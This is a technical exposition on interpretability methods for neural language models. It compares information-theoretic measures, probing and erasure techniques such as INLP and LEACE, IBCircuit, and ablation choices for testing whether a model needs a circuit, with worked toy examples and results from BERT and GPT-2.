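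Anyone with the weights can calculate what Y would be if A were 0 while X was 1. That calculation is an intervention, whether someone does it on paper or by overwriting an activation. The objection is correct that a neural network has no hidden causes, but that is no reason to skip interventions. The diagram alone can rule out an effect only where no path exists, and in a transformer the residual stream gives each head a path to nearly everything computed after it.

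### The best decoder and the model's own answer

Some theorems connect information with error rates, and they can seem to close the gap. Suppose the right answer V has M possible values, and somebody guesses it from the activation A and is wrong with probability P_e. Fano's inequality is

H(V | A) ≤ H_b(P_e) + P_e log₂(M − 1),

where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). To get from the guess to the right answer, one first has to learn whether the guess is right, which takes at most H_b(P_e) bits on average. If it is right, nothing remains to be learned. If it is wrong, M − 1 answers remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits.

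High remaining uncertainty therefore guarantees errors. Fifty equally likely answers have an entropy of 5.64 bits. If a component carries 2 bits about the answer, anyone guessing from that component alone will be wrong at least 47% of the time.

A companion bound limits the error from above. Someone who always picks the most probable answer given A has

P_e ≤ ½ H(V | A).

In the earlier two-head example, head A leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about two names. The bounds imply that the lowest possible error rate is between 25% and 41%, and it is actually 25%.

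Fano's inequality holds for every decoder, including the model's own later layers if they have no other source of information, but the companion bound holds only for the best decoder. Suppose A copies the right answer and the network outputs the opposite of A. Knowing A leaves no uncertainty about the right answer, so the best decoder never errs, but the network is always wrong.

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* presents both as bounds on the model's own error. It subtracts the information accumulated over the reasoning steps from the entropy of the answer, and concludes that more information makes a correct answer more likely. The lower bound is sound, provided the model's answer depends on the question only through the states at those steps, but the upper bound is not. The state at the first reasoning step depends on the question alone, and by the invertibility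 theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, it almost surely identifies the question. If each question has one right answer, no uncertainty about that answer remains before the model has written anything, so the upper bound would imply that reasoning models never make mistakes.

The theorems and the measured peaks also use different quantities. The bounds use the information each step adds to the steps before it, whereas the peaks show each step's score separately, so a peak may repeat information that was already there. The scores are also HSIC values, which are not in bits. The test that suppressed words such as "Wait" is much better evidence, although it concerns the words the model writes and not the activations behind them.

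In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed the activations of OLMo language models as they processed short lists of sentences, and asked the models where the disturbance was. A linear probe could recover the location even when the model's answer was wrong.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked the gap through training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After 1,000 training steps, a probe could already read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC of the largest model's own answer scores started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. The target may be easy to recover from the wording of the prompt, since a probe can read it so early. That would make the probe's success less remarkable, but it would not make the gap smaller.

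### What low information can rule out

Low mutual information with the answer can show that a component is not the only route by which the answer reaches the output. If all the information about the answer V reaches the output Y through component A, then I(V; Y) cannot exceed I(V; A), because processing cannot create information about the answer (the data processing inequality). GPT-2 small picks the right name 99.3% of the time, so its choice carries about 0.94 bits about the right name, assuming its mistakes fall equally on both names. A head that carries 0.189 bits therefore cannot be the only route.

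*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies the same logic to questions that need several steps of reasoning. If the model's output carries fewer bits than the answer requires, some errors are unavoidable.

A low probe score does not justify the inference, since it is only a lower bound on the information.

Because of synergy, a head that cannot be the only route may still be decisive, as each component of the XOR-network is. This could easily happen in the task with Mary and John. Suppose a head signals only whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence, and the prompts balance the order of the names. The signal carries 0 bits about whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", because you also need to know which name comes first. But if a name mover relies on the signal, flipping it makes the model copy the wrong name. Measuring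 the head together with the order of the names would reveal the dependence. Even a component that adds little information to the others may be decisive, as A is in the A-network, where it adds nothing to B.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, use the data processing inequality to argue that a model can use a property only if the property is extractable from its representations. They add that extractability does not prove use. The first claim holds for Shannon information in the network's whole state. It can fail for a single head, because several heads can together carry information that none of them carries alone (synergy). It is also not strictly valid for the linear probes that Lasri and colleagues used, because the information a linear probe can extract may increase from one layer to the next.

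### Erasing a property

The best-known early attempt to separate presence from use is amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They asked which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. Their procedure trains a linear classifier to recover a property from the model's activations, projects the activations so that the classifier's directions disappear, and then trains a new classifier on what is left. For a single direction θ the projection is

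P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. The cycle stops when a classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label, give or take a point. This method is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The experimenters then pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. If this did as much damage, they concluded there was no evidence the model uses the property. The table gives their results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it was predicting, a nearly trivial task on which it normally scores 94%.

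| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
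| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the baseline, yet erasing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property reduced performance. Six properties are too few to exclude a moderate correlation, but phrase boundaries are a clear example of readable information that this last stage of the model did not seem to need.

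The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall from 94% to 7% suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the procedure removed 738 directions, leaving little to predict words from. A further control gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to above 92% for every other property but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasure had removed other information too. When BERT had to fill in a blank instead, the procedure needed 820 directions, more than the space contains, and erasure and random removal both left accuracy at 4.67%.

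Elazar and colleagues also erased the broad part of speech of blanked-out words from one layer at a time. This did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the part of speech accurately only towards the top of the network. Someone who ranked layers by probe accuracy would have missed layer 3.

### Functional and spurious encodings

Lasri and colleagues made the test more informative by choosing a task that requires the property, in this case grammatical number. BERT has to fill the blank in "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", and it succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model does not use it. They used the same method to erase grammatical number from one layer at a time, either at the subject noun or at the blank.

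A linear probe on any layer could remove nearly all the uncertainty about the noun's number, but the model depended on that information only in the lower layers.

| Layer | Accuracy lost by erasing number at the noun | Accuracy lost by erasing number at the blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 27 to 32 points | 0 to 4 points |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 | 23 to 33 |

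Removing random directions lowered performance by at most 6 points and usually had no effect. From layer 9 upwards, the noun's activations still fully encoded its number, but the model no longer needed that information there, although it had been essential a few layers earlier.

In layer 8, probes could read the number at both the noun and the blank, yet erasing it from either place had almost no effect on performance. One would expect this if each could stand in for the other, as in the OR-network. Other words also relay the information. Performance fell by about 10 points when the blank was prevented from attending to the noun across several layers, and by up to about 40 when every word was.

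The model also encodes grammatical number differently in different places. Directions that erased number from nouns had little effect at the blank, and directions learned from verbs had little effect at the noun. Measuring how many bits a representation carries about number would not distinguish a direction that later layers use from one they do not use.

### When erasure removes too much or too little

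The conclusions depend on erasure removing only the intended property, but directions for different properties are rarely at right angles, so erasing one usually weakens others. Suppose one property lies along (1, 0) in a two-dimensional activation and another along (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the first coordinate erases the first property but also reduces the second to (0, 0.8). The second property loses a fifth of its strength, and hundreds of such deletions can ruin a representation.

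Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for three properties and compared INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also removes one direction per label in this experiment, and has been proven to remove all linear information about the property. Each cell gives word accuracy after erasure, then after removing the same number of random directions.

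| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than erasure for two of the three properties, so under the original rule those two results are not evidence that the model uses those properties. The replication needed to remove more directions than the original, which partly explains the difference. With the other methods, erasure did more harm than random removal in all three cases, and giving back the true labels restored accuracy to about 97%. BERT does appear to use grammatical relations, as the original study found, but the loss shrinks from 85 points to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

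Erasure can also miss a property that the model does use. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, on examples built so that the label depended on exactly two features. One model, a version of RoBERTa, had a task accuracy of about 80%. Erasing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, erasing both raised it by 0.3, and erasing even the correct label lowered it by only 1.6. The study suggests that erasure removed too few directions from a large and redundant representation. A model might instead have found a shortcut that avoids both features, though the study considers this unlikely. Either way, a null result after erasure is weak evidence that a model does not use a property, including for the phrase boundaries in BERT, where Elazar and colleagues removed only 22 and 36 directions.

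Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. They trained separate probes to check each intervention. Completeness is how closely the probe's prediction for the targeted property matches the intended result, and selectivity is how little its prediction for another property changes. Reliability combines the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

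The experiments used the same verb-agreement task in BERT. Each intervention was meant to alter the model's representation of the subject's ("boy") grammatical number without affecting that of a nearby noun ("keys"). In the last layer, INLP reached a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation across to the opposite number, reached a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. No method was reliable in every layer.

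The apparently strong case for replacing a value instead of deleting it comes partly from how the test works. After a successful deletion, the checking probe should give singular and plural equal probability. But the probe was never trained on an activation without number, because no English sentence produces one, and Canby and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for deletion's low scores. Deletion also causes a problem in the model itself. The later layers were never trained on such an activation either, so their response to it may have little to do with how they normally use number.

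### Newer tests of readable information

More recent experiments still find readable directions with little effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* ranked the features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe shifted the probe's reading by 24%, while ablating the shared features shifted it by 5% but changed more of the model's answers. The difference in changed answers was smaller when the experiment was repeated on five samples. Shared features flipped 10.5% of answers and probe-only features 5.9%, and the shared features flipped more in all five samples.

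Xun added a vector of length one along the probe's direction in each Pythia model. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this moved the answer no more than random vectors of the same length did, and in four early ones it moved the answer the wrong way. Larger vectors had no more effect in the cases Xun classed as null. These results count against using the probe's direction to control the answer. The models may still use the variable, since later layers could read it along another direction, as BERT does with nouns and verbs.

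Sometimes the informative directions serve many purposes. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe detected spatial information in the part of the BAGEL model that handles understanding. Intervening on one direction, and then on a group of 16, had no effect specific to spatial tasks. The paper interprets this as a sign that the information is entangled with the model's general capacity.

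Replacing an entire activation avoids having to find the right direction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict which animal a model would go on to name. For Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The study then replaced all the activations at the last token with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and changed its answer at all less than 30% of the time. The earlier words of the original prompt were still in place, so the model could have used them to work out its first choice again. The last token's activations therefore seldom settle the choice, but they may still contribute to it.

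## Measuring information while intervening

Patching and erasure show whether an answer changes, but they do not give a result in bits. Information measures such as I(Y; A) do, and they can be calculated from any probabilities, including those from a network in which the experimenter has set A. In that case, the result measures A's causal influence on Y.

### Information flow

To trace where the water in a river goes, one can add a dye that does not occur in it naturally. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, apply the same idea to information. If an experimenter injects random values at A that are unrelated to everything else in the system, any mutual information between those values and Y must have travelled from A to Y. (The comparison is imperfect, as they point out. Amounts of water add up and amounts of information do not, so a small injection does not reveal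 the flow in the undisturbed system.)

Their measure, information flow, is

flow(A → Y) = Σ p(a) Σ p(y | do(a)) log₂ [ p(y | do(a)) / p*(y) ],

where the sums run over the values of A and Y, and p*(y) is the average of p(y | do(a)) over the values of A. To calculate it, one first records how often A takes each value when the network runs normally. One then sets A to each value, whatever the input, and records how often each output follows. The flow is the mutual information between setting and output when the settings occur as often as A's natural values.

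In the OR-network, where A and B both copy a fair bit X, setting A to 1 makes the output 1. Setting A to 0 makes the output equal to B, which is 1 half the time. With the two settings weighted equally, the output is 1 three times in four, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Once the setting is known, the remaining entropy is 0 bits when A is 1 and 1 bit when A is 0, or 0.5 bits on average. The flow is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

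The flow from A also distinguishes the A-network (1 bit) from the B-network (0 bits), which observational measures cannot do.

In the XOR-network, however, the flow from A to Y is 0 bits, even though flipping A always flips the output. B is a random bit, so the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value A has. Ay and Polani handle such cases with a version of the measure that holds other components fixed. Here, this means setting B to 0 and then to 1, measuring the flow from A to Y each time, and averaging the two results, weighted by how often B naturally takes each value. The output equals A when B is set to 0 and is the opposite of A when B is set to 1. The flow is 1 bit in both cases, so the average is also 1 bit.

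Ay and Polani also describe a network that gives the same output as the A-network when A and B agree, but a random output when they differ. A and B never differ in normal operation, so both networks have the same observed probabilities. Yet the flow from A with B held fixed is 1 bit in the A-network and 0.31 bits in the other. The measure therefore depends on how a network responds to states that occur only under intervention. A language model's later layers may respond oddly to such states, as they may to erased activations.

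### Causal strength

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, intervene on a connection instead of a component. They treat the connection from A to Y as a wire, cut it, and feed the loose end with an independent sample, which is a value of A drawn at random from its natural distribution. A itself still has its normal value, and so does B. They then measure how far the network's behaviour has moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

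D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p log₂(p / q).

This is zero if P and Q are the same, and it is large when Q gives a low probability to things that often happen under P. With P as the normal network and Q as the cut one, the causal strength is

strength(A → Y) = Σ p(a, b) Σ p(y | a, b) log₂ [ p(y | a, b) / Σ p(a′) p(y | a′, b) ],

where a′ is the value fed into the cut wire and B stands for all the other direct causes of Y.

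In the OR-network, when X is 0, the normal output is 0. After the cut, Y receives a random bit in place of A, so the output is 0 half the time and the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. When X is 1, B supplies a 1, so the cut doesn't change the output and the divergence is 0. The average over the two values of X is 0.5 bits.

| Network | Mutual information I(Y; A) | Information flow from A | Flow with B held fixed | Causal strength of A → Y |
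|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B-network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR-network | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| XOR-network | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree only because X is 0 and 1 equally often. If X is 1 on 90% of runs, then in the OR-network the flow from A with B held fixed is 0.047 bits, while the causal strength is 0.332 bits. When B is set to 0, the flow formula still treats A as 1 with 90% probability, even though A and B are always equal in normal runs. Causal strength averages only over the pairs of values that occur in those runs.

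Janzing and colleagues illustrate the random sample with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the connection between vaccination and infection means handing out the same number of doses by lottery, regardless of age or wishes. They measure causal strength by comparing infections under the lottery with infections when people choose whether to be vaccinated. If the lottery gave each age group its usual share of the doses, the comparison would give only the conditional mutual information between vaccination and infection, given age.

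They also prove how the observational and interventional quantities are related:

strength(A → Y) = I(Y; A | B) + D[ p(Y | B) ‖ p_cut(Y | B) ].

Since the last term cannot be negative, conditional mutual information never overstates the causal strength. If A and B are independent, as in the XOR-network, the last term is zero, so the causal strength can be measured by observation alone. In the A-network, where B duplicates A, the conditional mutual information is zero and the last term accounts for the entire causal strength of one bit. Components of a language model are seldom independent, because they all respond to the same prompt.

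The gap also appears in larger systems. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, studied a cellular automaton, a row of two-state cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The information flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbour averaged 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy, an observational measure of how much one cell's state helps to predict another's next state once the second cell's own past is known, was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 when the calculation also included the neighbour on the other side. Much of the row repeats a regular pattern, so a cell's past predicts its future almost perfectly and its neighbours add almost nothing to the prediction, yet changing a neighbour would change what the cell does.

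Lizier and Prokopenko still consider transfer entropy useful because it picks out the patterns that travel across the row, which information flow does not distinguish from the background. They recommend using information flow first to find the causes, then transfer entropy to study the computation.

### The objection to information flow

Janzing and colleagues argue that information flow can miss an important connection whether or not the experimenter holds the other components fixed. Suppose B is a random bit in an early layer, A is a later component that copies it, and the output is 1 if the two differ. The output is then always 0. If the experimenter sets only A, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value A is given, so the flow is zero. If the experimenter also sets B, the formula weights each value of A by how often it occurs once B is set. A always copies B, so only one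 value counts, and the flow is again zero. Yet cutting the connection from A to the output makes the output wrong half the time, and the connection's causal strength is 1 bit.

If the copying is reversed, so that A is the early component and B copies it, the observed probabilities and the rule for the output stay the same. But setting B no longer determines A, so the flow with B held fixed rises to 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues consider this wrong, because the strength of the connection from A to the output should not depend on how A and B came to have the same value.

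An experimenter who set A and B separately, giving each value of A equal weight, would measure the full bit, so one could attribute the problem to the weights given to A's values rather than to the intervention. But the experimenter would no longer be using the measure that Ay and Polani defined.

The objection matters a great deal for language models. The prompt determines every activation, so holding the prompt fixed makes the information flow from every component zero by definition. With nothing held fixed, the flow can miss components whose effect depends on the prompt, such as the head imagined earlier that signals only whether the right name comes first or second. If the prompts balance the order of the names, setting the signal to "first" leads to "Mary" as often as to "John". Holding some of the other heads fixed may help, but the result then depends on which heads the researcher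 picks.

### Causal strength in a language model

Activation patching is enough to measure causal strength in a language model. We treat the model as three variables: the prompt, one component, and the output, which depends on both. For each prompt, we record the model's normal probabilities for the next token. We then patch in the component's activation from many other randomly chosen prompts, average the resulting probabilities, and calculate the KL divergence between the normal probabilities and this average. The causal strength is the mean of this divergence over prompts. Janzing and colleagues apply the same method to tables of data, shuffling one column to get the independent samples.

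Suppose a model normally gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and patching one head from random prompts brings the averages to 0.6 and 0.4. On this prompt the divergence is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.33 bits.

This calculation avoids most of the estimation problems that affect mutual information. The activations may have thousands of dimensions, but nobody has to estimate their distribution, because the model supplies the output probabilities. The main statistical risk is using too few random prompts, which makes the average imprecise and tends to make the estimate too high.

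The result still depends on the prompts. If X is 1 on 99% of runs, A scores only 0.08 bits in the A-network by either interventional measure because it rarely varies, even though it completely determines the output. An alternative measure, channel capacity, is the largest flow that any choice of frequencies for A could produce, and it would remain at 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as measuring factual influence and capacity as measuring potential influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. Factual influence also seems the better fit for a claim about what produces a behaviour on a stated set of prompts. Capacity is more suitable for finding out whether a component could ever control the output.

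### Adding up connections

The combined strength of a circuit's connections is not the sum of their individual strengths. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with a repetition code, in which several components copy the same bit and the output follows the majority. With three copies, cutting one connection replaces its bit with a random value but does not change the output, because the other two copies outvote it. Cutting two makes the output wrong a quarter of the time, for a strength of 0.415 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore suggest that none matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, 2026) reports a similar pattern in transformers, where important components may be detectable only under interventions that make them necessary.

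The strengths of separate connections can also add up to more than their joint strength. If A and B always agree and the output is 1 only when they differ, each connection has a strength of 1 bit, and the two together also have a strength of 1 bit. Cutting both connections can even have a smaller measured effect than cutting one. When the shared bit is 1 on 90% of runs, cutting one connection gives 0.469 bits and cutting both gives 0.286 bits, because two independent samples agree on most runs and so produce the usual output.

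Measuring the strength of a set of connections also requires deciding whether the samples should come from the same run. Janzing and colleagues draw each one independently, while Ay and Krakauer had earlier proposed keeping the samples related as they normally would be. For both connections in the OR-network, independent samples give 1.21 bits and samples from a single run give 1 bit. If A and B always agree and the output is 1 only when they differ, samples from a single run also agree, so the output stays at 0 and the strength of the pair is zero. Anyone who patches several heads at once must similarly choose between taking all the activations from one other prompt and taking each from a different prompt.

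(A strength of 1.21 bits for a two-way output may look like a mistake. It is a divergence, which measures how badly the cut network predicts the normal one, and the entropy of the output does not limit it.)

Two further properties complicate its use for circuits. A component that sends one bit to ten others has a total strength of 10 bits, so a component that feeds many others may score highly for that reason alone. The strength of a connection also measures only its effect on the component it feeds. In the B-network, the connection from X to A has a strength of 1 bit, even though A feeds nothing. A claim about behaviour therefore requires comparing the final outputs, as in the patching procedure above. Janzing and colleagues say that the right way to quantify influence may depend on the purpose.

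### IBCircuit

The measures so far score a component or connection that somebody has already chosen. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use information theory to search for the circuit. Their starting point is the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a compressed representation that keeps what is needed to predict a target and drops the rest. Applied to circuits, it becomes

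minimise −I(Y; C) + β I(G; C),

where Y is the full model's output, G is the full set of activations, C is the circuit, and β sets how much compression matters. A good circuit is one that is informative about the output while retaining little of the network.

Neither quantity can be calculated directly, so the method works by adding noise. Every attention head has a gate λ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with each head's activation h replaced by

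ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the head's activations in the current batch of prompts. An open gate (λ near 1) leaves the head alone, and a closed one (λ near 0) replaces it with noise. In a second version, every connection between components has its own gate. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts all the gates together. The components or connections with the most open gates become the circuit.

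To replace I(Y; C) with something they can calculate, Bian and colleagues derive the bound

I(Y; C) ≥ −average of [ D(y ‖ y_C) + H(y) ],

where y is the full model's distribution over outputs for a prompt and y_C is the distribution from the noised run. The entropy H(y) does not depend on the gates. Maximising the bound therefore means minimising the KL divergence between the full and the noised outputs. As a statement about bits the bound is empty, because its right-hand side is never positive and mutual information is never negative. The derivation drops a constant, the entropy of the output over all prompts. With it restored, the bound says that the noised run keeps at least I(Y; X) minus the average divergence, where X is the prompt. This is informative, and it leads to the same gates.

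For I(G; C) they use an upper bound, which charges each gate according to how far its noised activation differs from pure noise:

cost = −ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² − 1] / 2 + λ²(h − μ)² / (2σ²) nats.

A closed gate costs nothing. Averaged over a batch, a half-open gate costs 0.44 nats and a gate at 0.9 costs 2.21, and the cost rises without limit as λ approaches 1. (The paper's main text gives a shorter formula that does not follow from this one and, as printed, takes the logarithm of a negative number.)

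This penalty does not measure a head's relevance to the task. Because μ and σ are computed from the batch itself, the average of (h − μ)² / σ² over the batch is 1 for every component. The average penalty is therefore −ln(1 − λ) − λ + λ² for every head, so it cannot be used to distinguish a name mover from a head with no part in the task. Minimising it alone would close every gate, and only the divergence between outputs favours keeping particular gates open.

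### What the experiments tested

Bian and colleagues ran the method on GPT-2 with two tasks, indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John) and Greater-Than. Greater-Than gives the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 41. They scored the model on this task by the total probability it gave to valid years minus the total it gave to invalid ones.

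They first checked how well the method recovered the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. It beat three other automated methods on indirect object identification, but on Greater-Than it did worse than ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect. Leaving out the information penalty made recovery on indirect object identification slightly worse, while leaving out the divergence between outputs made it much worse, as one would expect if only the divergence depends on the task. The form of the information penalty still matters, because replacing it with a simpler penalty on open gates gave clearly worse circuits in most cases on Greater-Than.

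They then measured how well circuits of different sizes reproduced the model's behaviour.

| Task | Circuits made of heads | Circuits made of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Larger logit difference than rivals for small circuits, but smaller above 90 heads | Better than ACDC and edge attribution patching |
| Greater-Than | Worse than ACDC for small circuits, similar above 70 heads | Better than both, with a score above 50% even for very sparse circuits |

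In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the method gave a larger logit difference than edge attribution patching when circuits kept 30,000 to 70,000 of about 2.2 million connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection.

These comparisons test whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. Bian and colleagues kept the circuit and replaced all activations outside it with activations from altered prompts, which used arbitrary names in one task and a start year ending in "01" in the other. They did not report removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model, so their results do not show that the circuit is necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency with a faithfulness score, which is also a KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, and necessity with the accuracy that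 remains after the circuit is ablated.

Researchers can train the method without designing altered prompts for each task, an advantage that Bian and colleagues stress. But they needed such prompts to test the circuits, which weakens this advantage.

### Where the causal content comes from

*IBCircuit* replaces activations with noise, which is an intervention, although the paper's abstract contrasts the method with traditional causal interventions. Without this step, there would be no basis for saying that the method finds causes. The contrast is fair in one respect, since IBCircuit adjusts all its gates together, while methods like ACDC alter components one at a time.

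In the B-network, I(Y; C) measured by observation would be as high for a circuit containing only A as for one containing only B. With noise gates, closing A's gate leaves the output unchanged and closing B's gate ruins it, so training would keep B and drop A.

A closed gate comes close to the cut that Janzing and colleagues describe. It feeds later components a random value with the right mean and variance, and the training then measures a KL divergence from the normal output. The two methods differ in two main ways. First, IBCircuit uses Gaussian noise instead of sampling real activations, so later layers may receive values that no prompt would produce. Second, IBCircuit calculates the divergence for each noised run and then averages, while causal strength averages the outputs first. For the same noise, the IBCircuit figure is therefore always at least as high as the causal strength.

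Adjusting the gates together should help with redundancy, because training can account for the damage from closing several gates at once. But the information penalty also favours removing redundant copies. In the three-copy repetition code, closing one gate lowers the penalty without changing the output, and the objective doesn't determine which copy is removed. So a component's absence from the circuit is weak evidence that the normal model doesn't use it.

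### Selecting connections with a threshold

Most automated methods score every connection and then select a subset, often the highest-scoring ones, rather than training gates, as *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) changes the selection step by applying a single threshold to the whole network and adding a statistical test meant to limit the chance of including even one connection that has no real effect.

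Despite its name, the method scores connections by attribution, an estimate of how much each one affects the task metric, rather than by how many bits they carry. It enforces the selection with hard gates that switch connections on or off. Its proposed evaluation prioritises sufficiency and necessity, using the circuit performance ratio and the circuit–model distance. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that these measures track how well circuits preserve the model's behaviour as they retain more connections.

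An error limit of this kind would be better than an arbitrary cut-off, but it guards against only one kind of mistake. The method selects connections by their marginal contribution, and in the repetition code each connection adds nothing while the others are intact. If the scores come from the intact network, a threshold would reject all three connections, even though together they carry the whole answer.

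## Testing whether the behaviour needs the circuit

If a model needs a circuit for some behaviour, removing the circuit should weaken the behaviour. To measure this, an experimenter first fixes a score for the behaviour on a stated set of prompts, such as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The next decision is what value to put in place of each component's activation. The experimenter then runs the model with those values, lets everything outside the circuit compute as usual, and compares the loss with the loss from removing every candidate component. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call the result "kill". It is a necessity score:

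necessity = (intact score − score without the circuit) / (intact score − baseline score).

The baseline is the score after replacing every component that was a candidate for the circuit, which in their main experiments means every attention head. A necessity of 0 means that removing the circuit does not lower the score, and 1 means that it lowers the score as much as removing all the candidates. Necessity exceeds 1 if removing the circuit lowers the score even more, and is negative if removal raises it. If the baseline is 0, the name movers that Wang and colleagues ablated in GPT-2 small have a necessity of only 0.05, since ablating them lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to about 3.38.

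### What to put in the component's place

Suppose a head outputs 6 when the right answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". A later layer subtracts 5 from this output and adds the result to the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John"). Other components add 2 in favour of the right name, so the right name normally leads by 3. The table shows the effect of replacing the head's output in different ways.

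| Replacement | Value put in | Right name's lead | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 on "Mary" prompts, 7 on "John" prompts | What if the component writes nothing at all? |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | What if it writes its usual value, with nothing specific to this prompt? |
| Resampled from a random prompt | 6 or 4 | 3 or 1 | What if its output has no relation to this prompt? |
| Optimal constant | 5 | 2 | How well could the model do without information from this component? |
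| Patched from a matched prompt with the other answer | 4 on "Mary" prompts, 6 on "John" prompts | 1 | How much depends on what differs between the two prompts? |

The first four replacements all give an average lead of 2. But under zero ablation the model is wrong on half the prompts, because a zero makes the later layer overwhelmingly favour "John". With the mean instead of a zero, the model always picks the right name, so someone who measured accuracy only under zero ablation would wrongly conclude that the model cannot do the task without the head.

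Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways that replacing a component's output can raise the model's loss. The replacement deletes information about the prompt, and the experimenter wants to measure the effect of that deletion. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and push later layers into states that never arose in training. Either effect can produce a false positive, where replacing a component that contributes little raises the loss a lot.

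Their remedy is to use the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, normal output),

where L measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant in it.

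On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other three methods entirely to spoofing, but they concede that some spoofing can remain under optimal ablation, since every possible constant may convey something to later layers.

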